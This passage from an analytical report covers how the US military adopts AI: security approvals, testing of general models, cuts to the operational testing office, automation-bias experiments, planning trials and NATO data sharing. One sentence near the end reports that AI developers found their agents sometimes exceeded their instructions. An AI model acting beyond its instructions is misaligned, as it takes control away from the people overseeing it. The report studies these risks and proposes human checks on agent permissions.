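| 18 months | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 36 months | 6 | 12 | 26 |

The lag persists after the first approval. Suppose a unit submits the newest model for a 12-month review, and submits the next one only when that review ends. Each model is a year old when the unit starts using it and two years old when the unit replaces it.

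If the Pacific officer's review started at the same time as the contract, between October 2028 and June 2029, the tool would get its authority to operate between October 2029 and December 2030. December 2030 would be four years after the officer wrote up the need.

### Continuous authorisation and reciprocity

The Pentagon has two main ways to shorten the wait. One is continuous authorisation, in which officials approve the supplier's process for building, checking and monitoring software, so each update doesn't need a new review. An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run pioneered this in 2018, and the Pentagon set criteria for the whole department in 2024.

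Carroll points out that this speeds up updates but not first approvals. A supplier must still find an authorising official, learn what that official wants and build the automated checks. Claims of an "ATO (authority to operate) in a day" come from programmes that had already done this work. Established platforms also help, because software designed to run inside one can inherit more than 80% of its security measures.

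The other method is mutual recognition, which the Pentagon calls reciprocity, where one authorising official accepts another's assessment. Pentagon leaders issued guidance on it in 2024. John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, said they wanted to move faster without needing to "check everyone's homework", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon issues new guidance to address industry gripes about ATO process* (2024). In the Second Front survey, 97% of respondents thought more reciprocity would shorten approvals, but 44% called automatic recognition largely "aspirational" and another 9% thought it impossible.

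Officials often can't find each other's files or get permission to open them. When they can, the forms are unfamiliar and the security measures differ. An official who accepts a colleague's assessment takes on the blame for any breach and gains little in return. Many programmes give up and start a new file.

To counter that incentive, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires deadlines, written reasons for delays, a way to appeal against them and reports to Congress twice a year. If Congress publishes the reports, they could also supply the missing figures. But the act doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, whose approval the ship-matching tool would probably need too. The Pentagon announced a new system of continuous monitoring in September 2025. Its current chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in 2026 that an overhaul was under way, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon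 CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. The act and the monitoring system are both too recent to judge.

### Why general models are hard to test

Testing a narrow tool is fairly simple in principle. Testers show it ships whose identity they know and count the mistakes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, they need roughly 300 matches without a mistake, because a tool that made mistakes 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 299 matches right in a row (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05).

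That result holds only for the conditions of the test. To get the same assurance for ten types of ship, in three kinds of weather, with and without jamming, testers need 60 sets of 300 matches, or 18,000. If the supplier changes the model every three months and the testers repeat everything each time, they need 72,000 a year. A computer can replay that many recorded sightings quickly, but someone has to know the true identity of every ship, and recordings can't show how a tired crew uses the tool or how an enemy reacts to it.

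Testers can't list the conditions in which a general model will be used. A requirement for a missile specifies its range and accuracy, but an officer may ask a language model both to summarise a report and to compare plans of attack. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often language models make things up, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025 and models have improved since, so the spread between models is more informative than the rates themselves.

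Updates can also cause problems, because a new version may be better overall but worse at the task a unit depends on. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks, so it has to trust the suppliers' choice of questions. They want independent laboratories to test each new version on secret military data and to include trials with operators working at combat speed. AI could run many of the simulated tests, but live trials would still be needed to check that the simulations were accurate.

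### The last public score for Maven

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared an AI system, Maven, with human analysts on the same job. In the 2024 evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and the analysts 84%.

These figures predate the war with Iran and many changes to Maven. Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer figures in August 2026, and no later public comparison seems to have appeared. The software may now perform as well as the analysts or better. Better language models wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap, since Maven mainly used separate computer-vision software to recognise objects.

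The comparison also leaves out speed. A commander might reasonably prefer software that checks 1,000 images in the time an analyst checks ten, if people then review what it finds. But intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. Even if 99% were correct, ten an hour would be wrong. Without a current error rate, nobody can say how many people are needed to check the decisions.

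### Fire Scout and Patriot

The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter for surveillance and targeting, shows how long approval can take. Steckler recounts that commanders submitted an urgent request in 2011, the Navy signed a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew in 2013. The Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

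Engineers were still developing the helicopter during the six-year wait, so testing alone didn't cause it. The same is true of THAAD, an American missile-defence system. Its tests began in 1995 and it entered service in 2008, after years of failures that the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. Without the tests, the Army would have received the missiles sooner, but they wouldn't have worked.

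The Patriot air-defence system shows the danger of not understanding how a weapon fails. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were working largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. A Pentagon advisory panel found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the crews had no way to question the sensor data.

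Kane and Chaudhry use the Patriot as a warning against fielding AI too quickly. The example is awkward because Patriot had decades of testing, and more tests of the same kind might not have saved the aircrew. Crews needed trials that deliberately broke the system's assumptions, for example by presenting a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile. They also needed a way to recognise the failure when it happened. General models need the same sort of trial and can fail in many more ways.

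### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam. The office oversees the services' tests of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and its contractor support ended within seven days (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He said the office had been doing redundant work that the law didn't require.

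Published accounts of the cut range from half to three-quarters, mainly because they start from different numbers. The order gives only the final size. Military Times (2025) reported that the office previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. In the federal auditors' later review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August 2026, cites the same review but gives 126.

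| What the count covers | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff in post | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilians in post | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts, from the auditors' table | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorised civilian posts, from the lawmakers' letter | 126 | 30 | 76% |

Some reports put the remaining staff at 46 because they count the one permitted senior executive separately, but the order includes that person among the 30 civilians. The often-quoted cut of 74% would mean starting with about 115 civilians, which doesn't match any of these counts.

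The office's budget fell by almost 80%, a larger cut than its staff took by most counts, because it had spent much of its money on contractors. Hegseth expected to save over $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that the office had spent about $389 million in fiscal 2025 by the time of the order, so the saving would be about 77% of that.

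The office has since recovered a little. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to GAO. It had also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons besides the loss of staff. It therefore had about four programmes per civilian post in January, compared with about three before the order and nearly six just after it.

The auditors found that the changes streamlined some work, but staff said they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the contract stopped. Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its legal duties, according to CBS News.

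The office may not oversee many AI tools at all. The lawmakers noted in their letter that the office oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying equipment, and the office's staff fear that the services could use that route to avoid tests. The lawmakers also complained that the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn whether a weapon worked.

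### Thirty days from release to use

While the testing office shrank, the deadlines for new AI models became much shorter. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. It also made this a main criterion for buying models. A 12-month review would have to become about 12 times faster to meet that deadline. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can't waive the laws behind the security review and operational testing.

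The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for a tool that drafts emails, but it is much harder to defend for one that picks targets. The 30-day rule applies equally to both.

Trump reinforced the push on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to make frontier models widely available "without delay" and to revise their buying procedures within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that it also requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could contain such a deadline.

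NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, asks for standard testing methods by early October, and calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Officials must send the methods to the White House for review before any publication, so they could have met the deadline without the public knowing. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office to do the assurance work or direct money to it.

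Another clause requires agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling a model or changing it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause responds to the dispute with Anthropic, but it would also help testers, who need to know that the model in use is the one they examined. Agencies have to keep this control while updating models rapidly, so they need tests they can repeat quickly.

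Outsiders can partly check compliance with the 30-day rule by comparing the date a company releases a model with the date it appears on GenAI.mil. This comparison doesn't cover secret networks or show whether anyone tested the model in between.

### Whether less testing means faster adoption

Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing is self-defeating, because troops learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. Steckler offers some support with the example of the Switchblade drone, which the Pentagon bought quickly for Replicator. Limited early testing had left the drone unprepared for jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly.

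Maven is evidence against them. Its users doubled to more than 100,000 in 2026, although its last public score was well below that of human analysts. Having an account doesn't prove that someone trusts the software, but poor test results didn't stop the number of users from growing. Over-reliance may be at least as great a danger as avoidance.

Ukraine now approves some uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, and soldiers finish the testing at the front. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This works because pilots can see when a drone misses or loses its signal, and the drones are cheap enough that the army loses little while soldiers test them.

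With the Pacific officer's tool, by contrast, a sailor may never find out that it matched a radar track to the wrong ship, and so would have no reason to stop using it. Early use would produce experience but few verified results, and the first obvious failure might be an attack on the wrong vessel. One such incident could make commanders withdraw the tool from every unit for years, far longer than the few months saved on testing.

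The security review is the better place to save time. Kane and Chaudhry propose giving fast-changing models provisional security approval and monitoring them continuously, while keeping accuracy testing separate and compulsory. Most of the 12 to 18 months comes from queues, unclear requirements and repeated paperwork, which a determined government could reduce without learning any less about the software. It could also waive much of the testing in a war for survival, when a late weapon may lead to more deaths than a flawed one. This would get the AI into service sooner, but commanders would discover its failures in combat.

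## Changing doctrine and training, and earning trust

Once the ship-matching tool has its approvals, a technician can install it in an afternoon. But if patrol aircraft keep flying routes set the day before, and the staff reads the tool's matches at the next morning's meeting, the unit will know more about Chinese ships without acting any differently. To benefit, it has to send an aircraft while a match is still fresh, which means changing who may divert the aircraft, what the crews practise and how much checking a match needs first.

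### Biddle on force employment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that choices like these, which he calls force employment, explain the results of battles better than numbers or equipment do. In his account, armies since 1918 have survived modern firepower by using demanding methods. Attackers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while supporting fire forces the defenders to keep their heads down. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves.

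Germany broke through the British front in March 1918 with such methods, although the weapons of the time favoured the defender. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans had, supported by heavy bombers. They advanced in exposed masses against a deep German defence and lost hundreds of tanks without breaking through. Biddle also refought a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in a computer simulation. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts, even though the Americans kept their superior equipment.

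Biddle argues that better weapons mainly increase the harm a force suffers when it fights badly. On this view, AI would help a skilled force most against an unskilled one.

Critics replied that Biddle's evidence comes from land battles between armies. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked in a 2005 review whether Biddle had produced a theory of war or only of battle. Knowing that an army won also makes it easier to conclude that it used its equipment well. Equipment matters more at sea and in the air, where there is less cover and a longer-range radar or missile can decide a fight early. Biddle's argument therefore applies best to AI that ground forces use in combat, and hardly at all to AI used by a hacking unit.

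### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army spent a decade pairing attack helicopters with drones and got very little from it. Steckler (2026), in *Army Aviation’s Wasted Decade*, gives the fullest account, which draws partly on his own service in one of the units.

Teaming helicopters with drones worked well at first. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq used Apaches with armed and unarmed drones to find roadside bombs and important targets. Its soldiers kept modifying the drones and used some to relay radio messages where ground towers couldn't reach. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said that the share of missions in which his troops killed the enemy without American casualties rose from 80% to as much as 95%. That is a commander's figure for his own unit, but others were enthusiastic too. An officer told Breaking Defense that drones had helped his Apache battalion in about 60% of its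 direct-fire missions in Afghanistan.

In the mid-2010s the Army put Apaches and drones into the same squadrons. It was retiring its scout helicopter and filled the gap with the Shadow, an unarmed surveillance drone it already owned. The Shadow was cheaper than an armed drone and could send video to the Apache's cockpit. After forming the first squadron, the Army planned to form nine more over the next four and a half years, according to DVIDS's *1AD CAB conducts first teamed Apache, drone exercise*. An officer in the first squadron said the aim was to give drone operators "a gun pilot mentality".

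The Apache and the Shadow drone were a poor match. Apache crews could launch almost immediately, but the Shadow took off slowly, needed a proper runway and couldn't fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. It was also as loud as a lawnmower, which gave away crews who had trained to stay hidden. Badly placed antennas disrupted the link to the cockpit, and the pilots were already busy. The drone operators had much less training than the pilots and learned their job in a different state. When a Shadow crashed, the Army investigated almost as if it had lost a helicopter with people aboard, so units had good reason not to experiment.

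Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they went to the Middle East. One company commander told Steckler that other surveillance aircraft there were "more reliable and lethal".

The Army nevertheless continued until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, largely for persisting with the Shadow. The squadron had qualified Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of gunnery, but only in exercises arranged around the drone's limits. Months after the Army announced that it would end the pairing, an Army journal was still praising it in late 2024. Apaches now work with the larger Gray Eagle drone, but there are far fewer Gray Eagles than helicopters, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*.

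A better drone might have done better, but the Army resisted change and chose the Shadow because it wanted a helper for pilots rather than a new way to fight. The Army then refused to give up on the drone when it failed, because officers won promotion by persevering and reporting success, and those who questioned the project were told they weren't trying hard enough. Pressure from above to adopt AI weakens resistance to change, but it worsens this second problem by making it harder for a captain to report that a tool doesn't work. The monthly progress reports in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy will be useful only if project leaders can safely report failure. Outsiders can learn more from what units take to war than from awards or official papers.

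Training and doctrine still lag behind deliveries. Steckler found that Replicator, the Pentagon's crash programme to buy drones, supplied units with drones but no new doctrine to guide their use. The US Army's course on small attack drones had 28 soldiers in its August 2025 class and lasts three weeks, while soldiers in Ukraine say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. War can overcome resistance to new weapons, though. Ukraine's senior leaders at first looked down on small attack drones as low-tech, until demand from the front changed their minds.

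### Adding AI to a staff or redesigning it

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, draft plans and turn a commander's decisions into orders. It normally has separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply. If each section gets an AI assistant but nothing else changes, officers write faster but still wait for other sections to approve their drafts. Factories likewise gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor when they kept the old layout.

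In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose smaller headquarters built around AI agents. They compare three designs and prefer the Adaptive Staff Model, which Jensen explains in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*. In this model, agents continuously revise the plans as reports arrive, officers question and correct them, and the commander always has a current list of options. His team tested the designs with several AI models in three scenarios of a Chinese attack on Taiwan (a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing), and the adaptive design did best each time. That makes it worth trying, but the test can't show how tired officers would run such a headquarters under fire. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military.

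Some practical evidence suggests that staffs could shrink. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a targeting team of 20 in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as an operation in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. Conditions were very different in the two cases, so the true reduction in staff may be smaller. A small headquarters is also harder for an enemy to find, but it can't do the same work by hand if jamming cuts it off from its AI.

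The opposing case is that the Pentagon has reorganised too early in the past. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, recalls the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s, which replaced its regiments with battle groups meant to disperse on a nuclear battlefield. The groups were hard to command and too small for long fights, and they left the Army less ready for other wars for nearly a decade. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning itself around robots and networked vehicles that never worked well enough, and lost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, wants the military to use AI now for intelligence, logistics and office work, but to delay any reorganisation until operators know and trust the tools.

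Waiting is risky too. In 1940 France had spread many of its tanks among its infantry and lost to an army that had reorganised around tanks. Plummer's argument also rests on the unreliability of AI in 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Still, he and Jensen both want more experiments with real units. The sensible next step is to give one headquarters the new design and keep the others as they are, because an army can reverse that change in weeks.

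Kreps (2025) points out in *AI on the Frontline* that militaries now often use AI in combat before they have doctrine for it. India deployed an AI air-defence network in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. In a Pacific exercise, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone, although no directive or training covered the tactic. Such improvisation is quick, but it helps only the soldier who thought of the tactic until other units learn it.

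### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has run the best-documented trials of AI-assisted planning, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies bring or build planning tools over about two weeks in Las Vegas, and military personnel work on simulated problems with and without the tools. A typical problem is how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. A larger experiment called MASH connected several tools in May 2026.

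| Experiment | Staff without AI | AI, or staff using it | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | No figure | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Some AI plans wouldn't have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figures yet |

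The DASH-2 figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which calculated that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. But the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so somebody had to check every plan. If each check takes two minutes, the AI's ten plans are ready after just over 20 minutes and the staff's three after 22. With checking included, the AI is less than four times faster per plan.

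DASH-3 produced the most impressive result. According to the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), teams from six companies and one Air Force unit supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The headline comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance, which favors the AI. It would be fairer to also report how the average tool or the best human team performed. The account doesn't give the number of people or plans the percentages cover.

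Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of background and one hour to solve them. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data in advance, which a staff at war might not have time to do. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and they handled only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would save about 8% of the time.

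MASH went further by linking tools that identified a problem, matched forces to it and proposed plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. A week's practice probably explains some of that gain, though hardly all of it. The Air Force was still analysing the data when the article appeared. A later DASH experiment added mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no performance figures.

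These trials are good evidence that AI can draft plans much faster than people and, with enough preparation, better ones. But they are only weak evidence that a force using those plans would win more battles, because nobody tested the plans against an intelligent opponent.

### Matching trust to reliability

Users should rely on a tool about as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. Accepting a machine's wrong answer without enough checking is called automation bias, and the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 did this. Users can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's good answer in favour of their own worse judgement.

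In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and her co-authors call this a case of algorithm aversion and say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. Kreps says that the system misidentified it, but that investigators blamed the crew for misreading ambiguous signals under stress. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. The crew therefore had better information than they used, whether or not the system had labelled the aircraft correctly.

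In a more recent case of too little reliance, a defence official told Steckler that the captain of an American warship in the Red Sea postponed an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. If the update worked, the delay left the ship without its help. But the captain had no doctrine or training for judging it, and a bad update could have been fatal with missiles in the air. Although the captain's decision was reasonable, the Navy failed by not answering those doubts before the ship sailed.

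In the largest experiment on military automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 ordinary adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background.

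In May the Air Force said it would teach every airman the basics of AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, as that pattern suggests, basic lessons could replace one error with another unless they include practice at catching the AI's mistakes. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't prove that training has this effect.

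Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often. They changed them in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Neither factor had much effect on the civilians, who followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the relevant trials in the easier rounds.

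Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025. The advice was wrong about half the time whatever its label, so the experiment measured how people responded to a description of the advice's reliability rather than to its track record.

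In the accompanying survey, the share of cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial uses exceeded the share who disagreed by 88 percentage points, compared with 73 points among the civilians. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 7 points, while civilians agreed by a margin of 27 points. Earlier surveys of military personnel by Paul Lushenko, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found trust in AI combined with conservative views about its use and oversight. These surveys measure attitudes toward AI in general, and an officer may behave quite differently when using a particular tool on duty.

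Better AI can make the problem harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the ship-matching tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 matches and alert sailors catch 90 of them, leaving ten. A better version makes ten mistakes. If the sailors now catch half, five remain. If they stop checking, all ten remain, and the improvement has saved work without making the result more accurate.

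Experience can build trust quickly. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH-3 as a sceptic and told Henley that her trust grew as she worked with tools whose plans were "about 80% solutions". She treated the plans as an imperfect starting point, which is roughly the right attitude. But users can't learn how a tool fails in combat from two weeks of good results in a simulation.

Kreps proposes common rules for acting on an AI's stated confidence. High confidence could permit immediate action, medium confidence would require a person to review the result, and low confidence would mean collecting more information. The rules would work only if the scores were accurate, meaning that matches scored at 95% were right about 95% of the time. Checking this requires verified results, which Maven's users apparently lacked in Iran.

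Agents that act on their own need tighter limits than tools that only give advice. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that agents will require new permissions, doctrine and training. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had sometimes exceeded their instructions, which gives soldiers some reason for caution. The Pacific officer could let an agent match ships and draft a request for a patrol aircraft but leave the decision to launch to a person, and widen the agent's permissions as its record improved.

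## Working with allies

The Pacific officer's ship-matching tool would cover much more ocean if Australian and Japanese aircraft also sent it their sightings. American plans for a war in Europe or the Pacific rely on allies' bases, sensors and weapons, so the military payoff of American AI depends partly on whether those allies can supply it with data and act on the results.

### One sighting, three countries

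Suppose an Australian drone films a warship. Its operators send the sighting to an American headquarters, where the tool matches it with a satellite image and identifies a Chinese destroyer. The only missiles in range belong to a Japanese shore battery, and six things have to match before Japan can fire them.

| What has to match | Where the report can stop |
|---|---|
| Data formats | The American software can't read the Australian record of the ship's position or type |
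| Networks | No approved connection links the two countries' secret networks |
| Confidence in models | American staff don't know how often the Australian detector is wrong, so they check the film by hand |
| Security clearances | The match relies on satellite intelligence that the Japanese officers may not see |
| Export permission | Washington hasn't licensed the software that the battery needs to receive the target |
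| Rules for using force | The Japanese commander has no authority to fire yet |

A report of a ship's position may be useless if it arrives late. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 67 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 9,700 square kilometres after an hour. If an official takes an hour to release the position, the battery can't use it unless somebody is still tracking the ship.

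Allies may also act differently on the same information. Kreps writes that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. She imagines two allied teams watching the same video feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to check, so the strike is late and aircraft waste fuel.

A common threshold wouldn't solve this if one ally's scores were less accurate than another's. Suppose two countries' detectors each identify 100 ships with 90% confidence. If the first is right 90 times and the second 70 times, the second country makes three times as many mistakes under the same rule. Kreps proposes attaching the model's version, its threshold and the supporting evidence to every recommendation. She also wants exercises in which several countries' units receive identical data, so that commanders can see where their responses differ.

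Governments keep the final say over their own forces, and better targeting data doesn't change that. During NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya, national officers at the operations centre could refuse targets assigned to their country's aircraft.

### Why NATO needs common standards

If each pair of NATO's 32 members made its own arrangement for exchanging data, they would need 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 arrangements, and a new member would add 32 more. With a common standard, each member adapts its systems once, so 32 adaptations are enough, and a new member adds one. Some of this advantage disappears when the standard changes, because members upgrade at different times.

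NATO has had trouble for decades getting its members' equipment and networks to work together. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) mentions secure radios that can't communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that don't fit foreign tanks. In Afghanistan, countries brought their own classified networks, and NATO didn't connect the main ones until 2010, seven years after it took command.

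Federated Mission Networking grew out of that experience. It is a set of technical standards and procedures that members and some partner countries use to connect their national networks for a particular mission. Engineers test their systems together at an annual exercise in Poland. A successful test shows that two systems can exchange a message, but either government may still forbid sending it.

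The American counterpart is the Mission Partner Environment, a group of networks and services through which US commands share information with allies. It is meant to end the practice of building a separate network for each coalition. The labelling policy that the Pentagon's inspector general recommended in 2025 was for this environment. Without a label showing who may see a sighting, software cannot forward it automatically.

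NATO already has standards for such labels. One sets out how to record the secrecy of a piece of data, and another how to attach that record to the data. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version of Maven complies with both.

### Permission to share

American officials decide which intelligence and technology an ally may receive. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) examined how the Pentagon makes these decisions, which affect more than 100 foreign governments and international organisations. Officials told the auditors about problems with how the process worked, and the Pentagon was reforming it. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, reports that the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms by mid-2026. These reforms are changes in procedure, so completing them doesn't prove that allies now get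 answers faster.

AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, has loosened the export rules. A State Department exemption, published in the Federal Register (2024), lets approved users in the three countries exchange defence equipment and services without a licence. It applies only within those countries' territory and doesn't cover anything on an Excluded Technology List. The US Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* adds that some sensitive items may be transferred only through sales between governments.

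Critics think the list is too long. One researcher complained that trade controls can determine whether an Australian technician "is even allowed to look at" a technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025). In July 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, asked Congress to shorten the list.

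American and Australian officials had agreed in February to make the fullest use of the exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), which suggests that the exemptions were not yet being fully used. For the Pacific officer, the exemption could make it easier to build the tool with Australian companies. It doesn't help with the battery in Japan, which isn't a member of AUKUS, or authorize the release of satellite intelligence.

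### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency finalised the purchase of its own Maven on 25 March 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's military operations (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, partly because NATO considered only one supplier (Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). NATO, with 32 member countries, therefore bought this software much faster than the Pacific officer could get new money through the American budget.

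The technical work also went quickly. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, said in 2026 that his team of eight had connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year and obtained authority to operate on NATO's secure network in under six months (AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*). On 22 June the system met all the command's technical requirements, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

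Those achievements concern fielding, and there is much less public evidence of integration. The Joint Warfare Centre used Maven in a 2026 exercise to automate the script and the opposing side's moves. That is useful, but it doesn't test whether one country's sighting can reach another's weapon in time. David told AFCEA's conference that his team was still working on that link. In November he said that generals and admirals supported Maven but that many officers of his own rank preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint" (Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*).

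All 32 NATO members have access to the alliance's Maven system, according to Forces News, but far fewer have bought it for their own forces. NATO's military headquarters told Rozouvan in 2025 that Maven was already active in nine member countries, but did not say how widely each used it. In July 2026 The Times reported that Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had signed up and that France and Germany were opposed, according to a translation by the Russian state outlet InoSMI (2026). Poland followed in November with a five-year, $300 million contract (Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026)). No complete public list of adopters seems to exist.

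### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has begun to share its combat data with partners. In 2026 it gave Britain access to battlefield data for training AI and opened its training platform to British companies. Old recordings are easier to share than a live feed because they reveal less about where troops are now. If foreign developers train their models on Ukraine's own platform, Ukraine can keep control of the recordings.

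Shared training data could make allies' detectors agree more often, which would help with the problem of confidence. But it could also make all of them miss the same decoy, so allies should keep some test data of their own.

Ukraine's experience also suggests that a country can use American software without giving up its own. Its forces use Maven widely, according to Reuters (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, The Jerusalem Post). They also have Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and other sensor data. Kreps reports that Delta began with NATO's sponsorship and that its developers now deliver updates in days.

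### One American system or several European ones

Countries that buy the same platform can work together sooner, because much of the conversion between formats is already done. Before choosing Maven, Poland assessed how well it would work with NATO's commands (Rzeczpospolita, *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system*, 2026). When the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) renewed its agreement with Palantir, it described the software as interoperable with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies.

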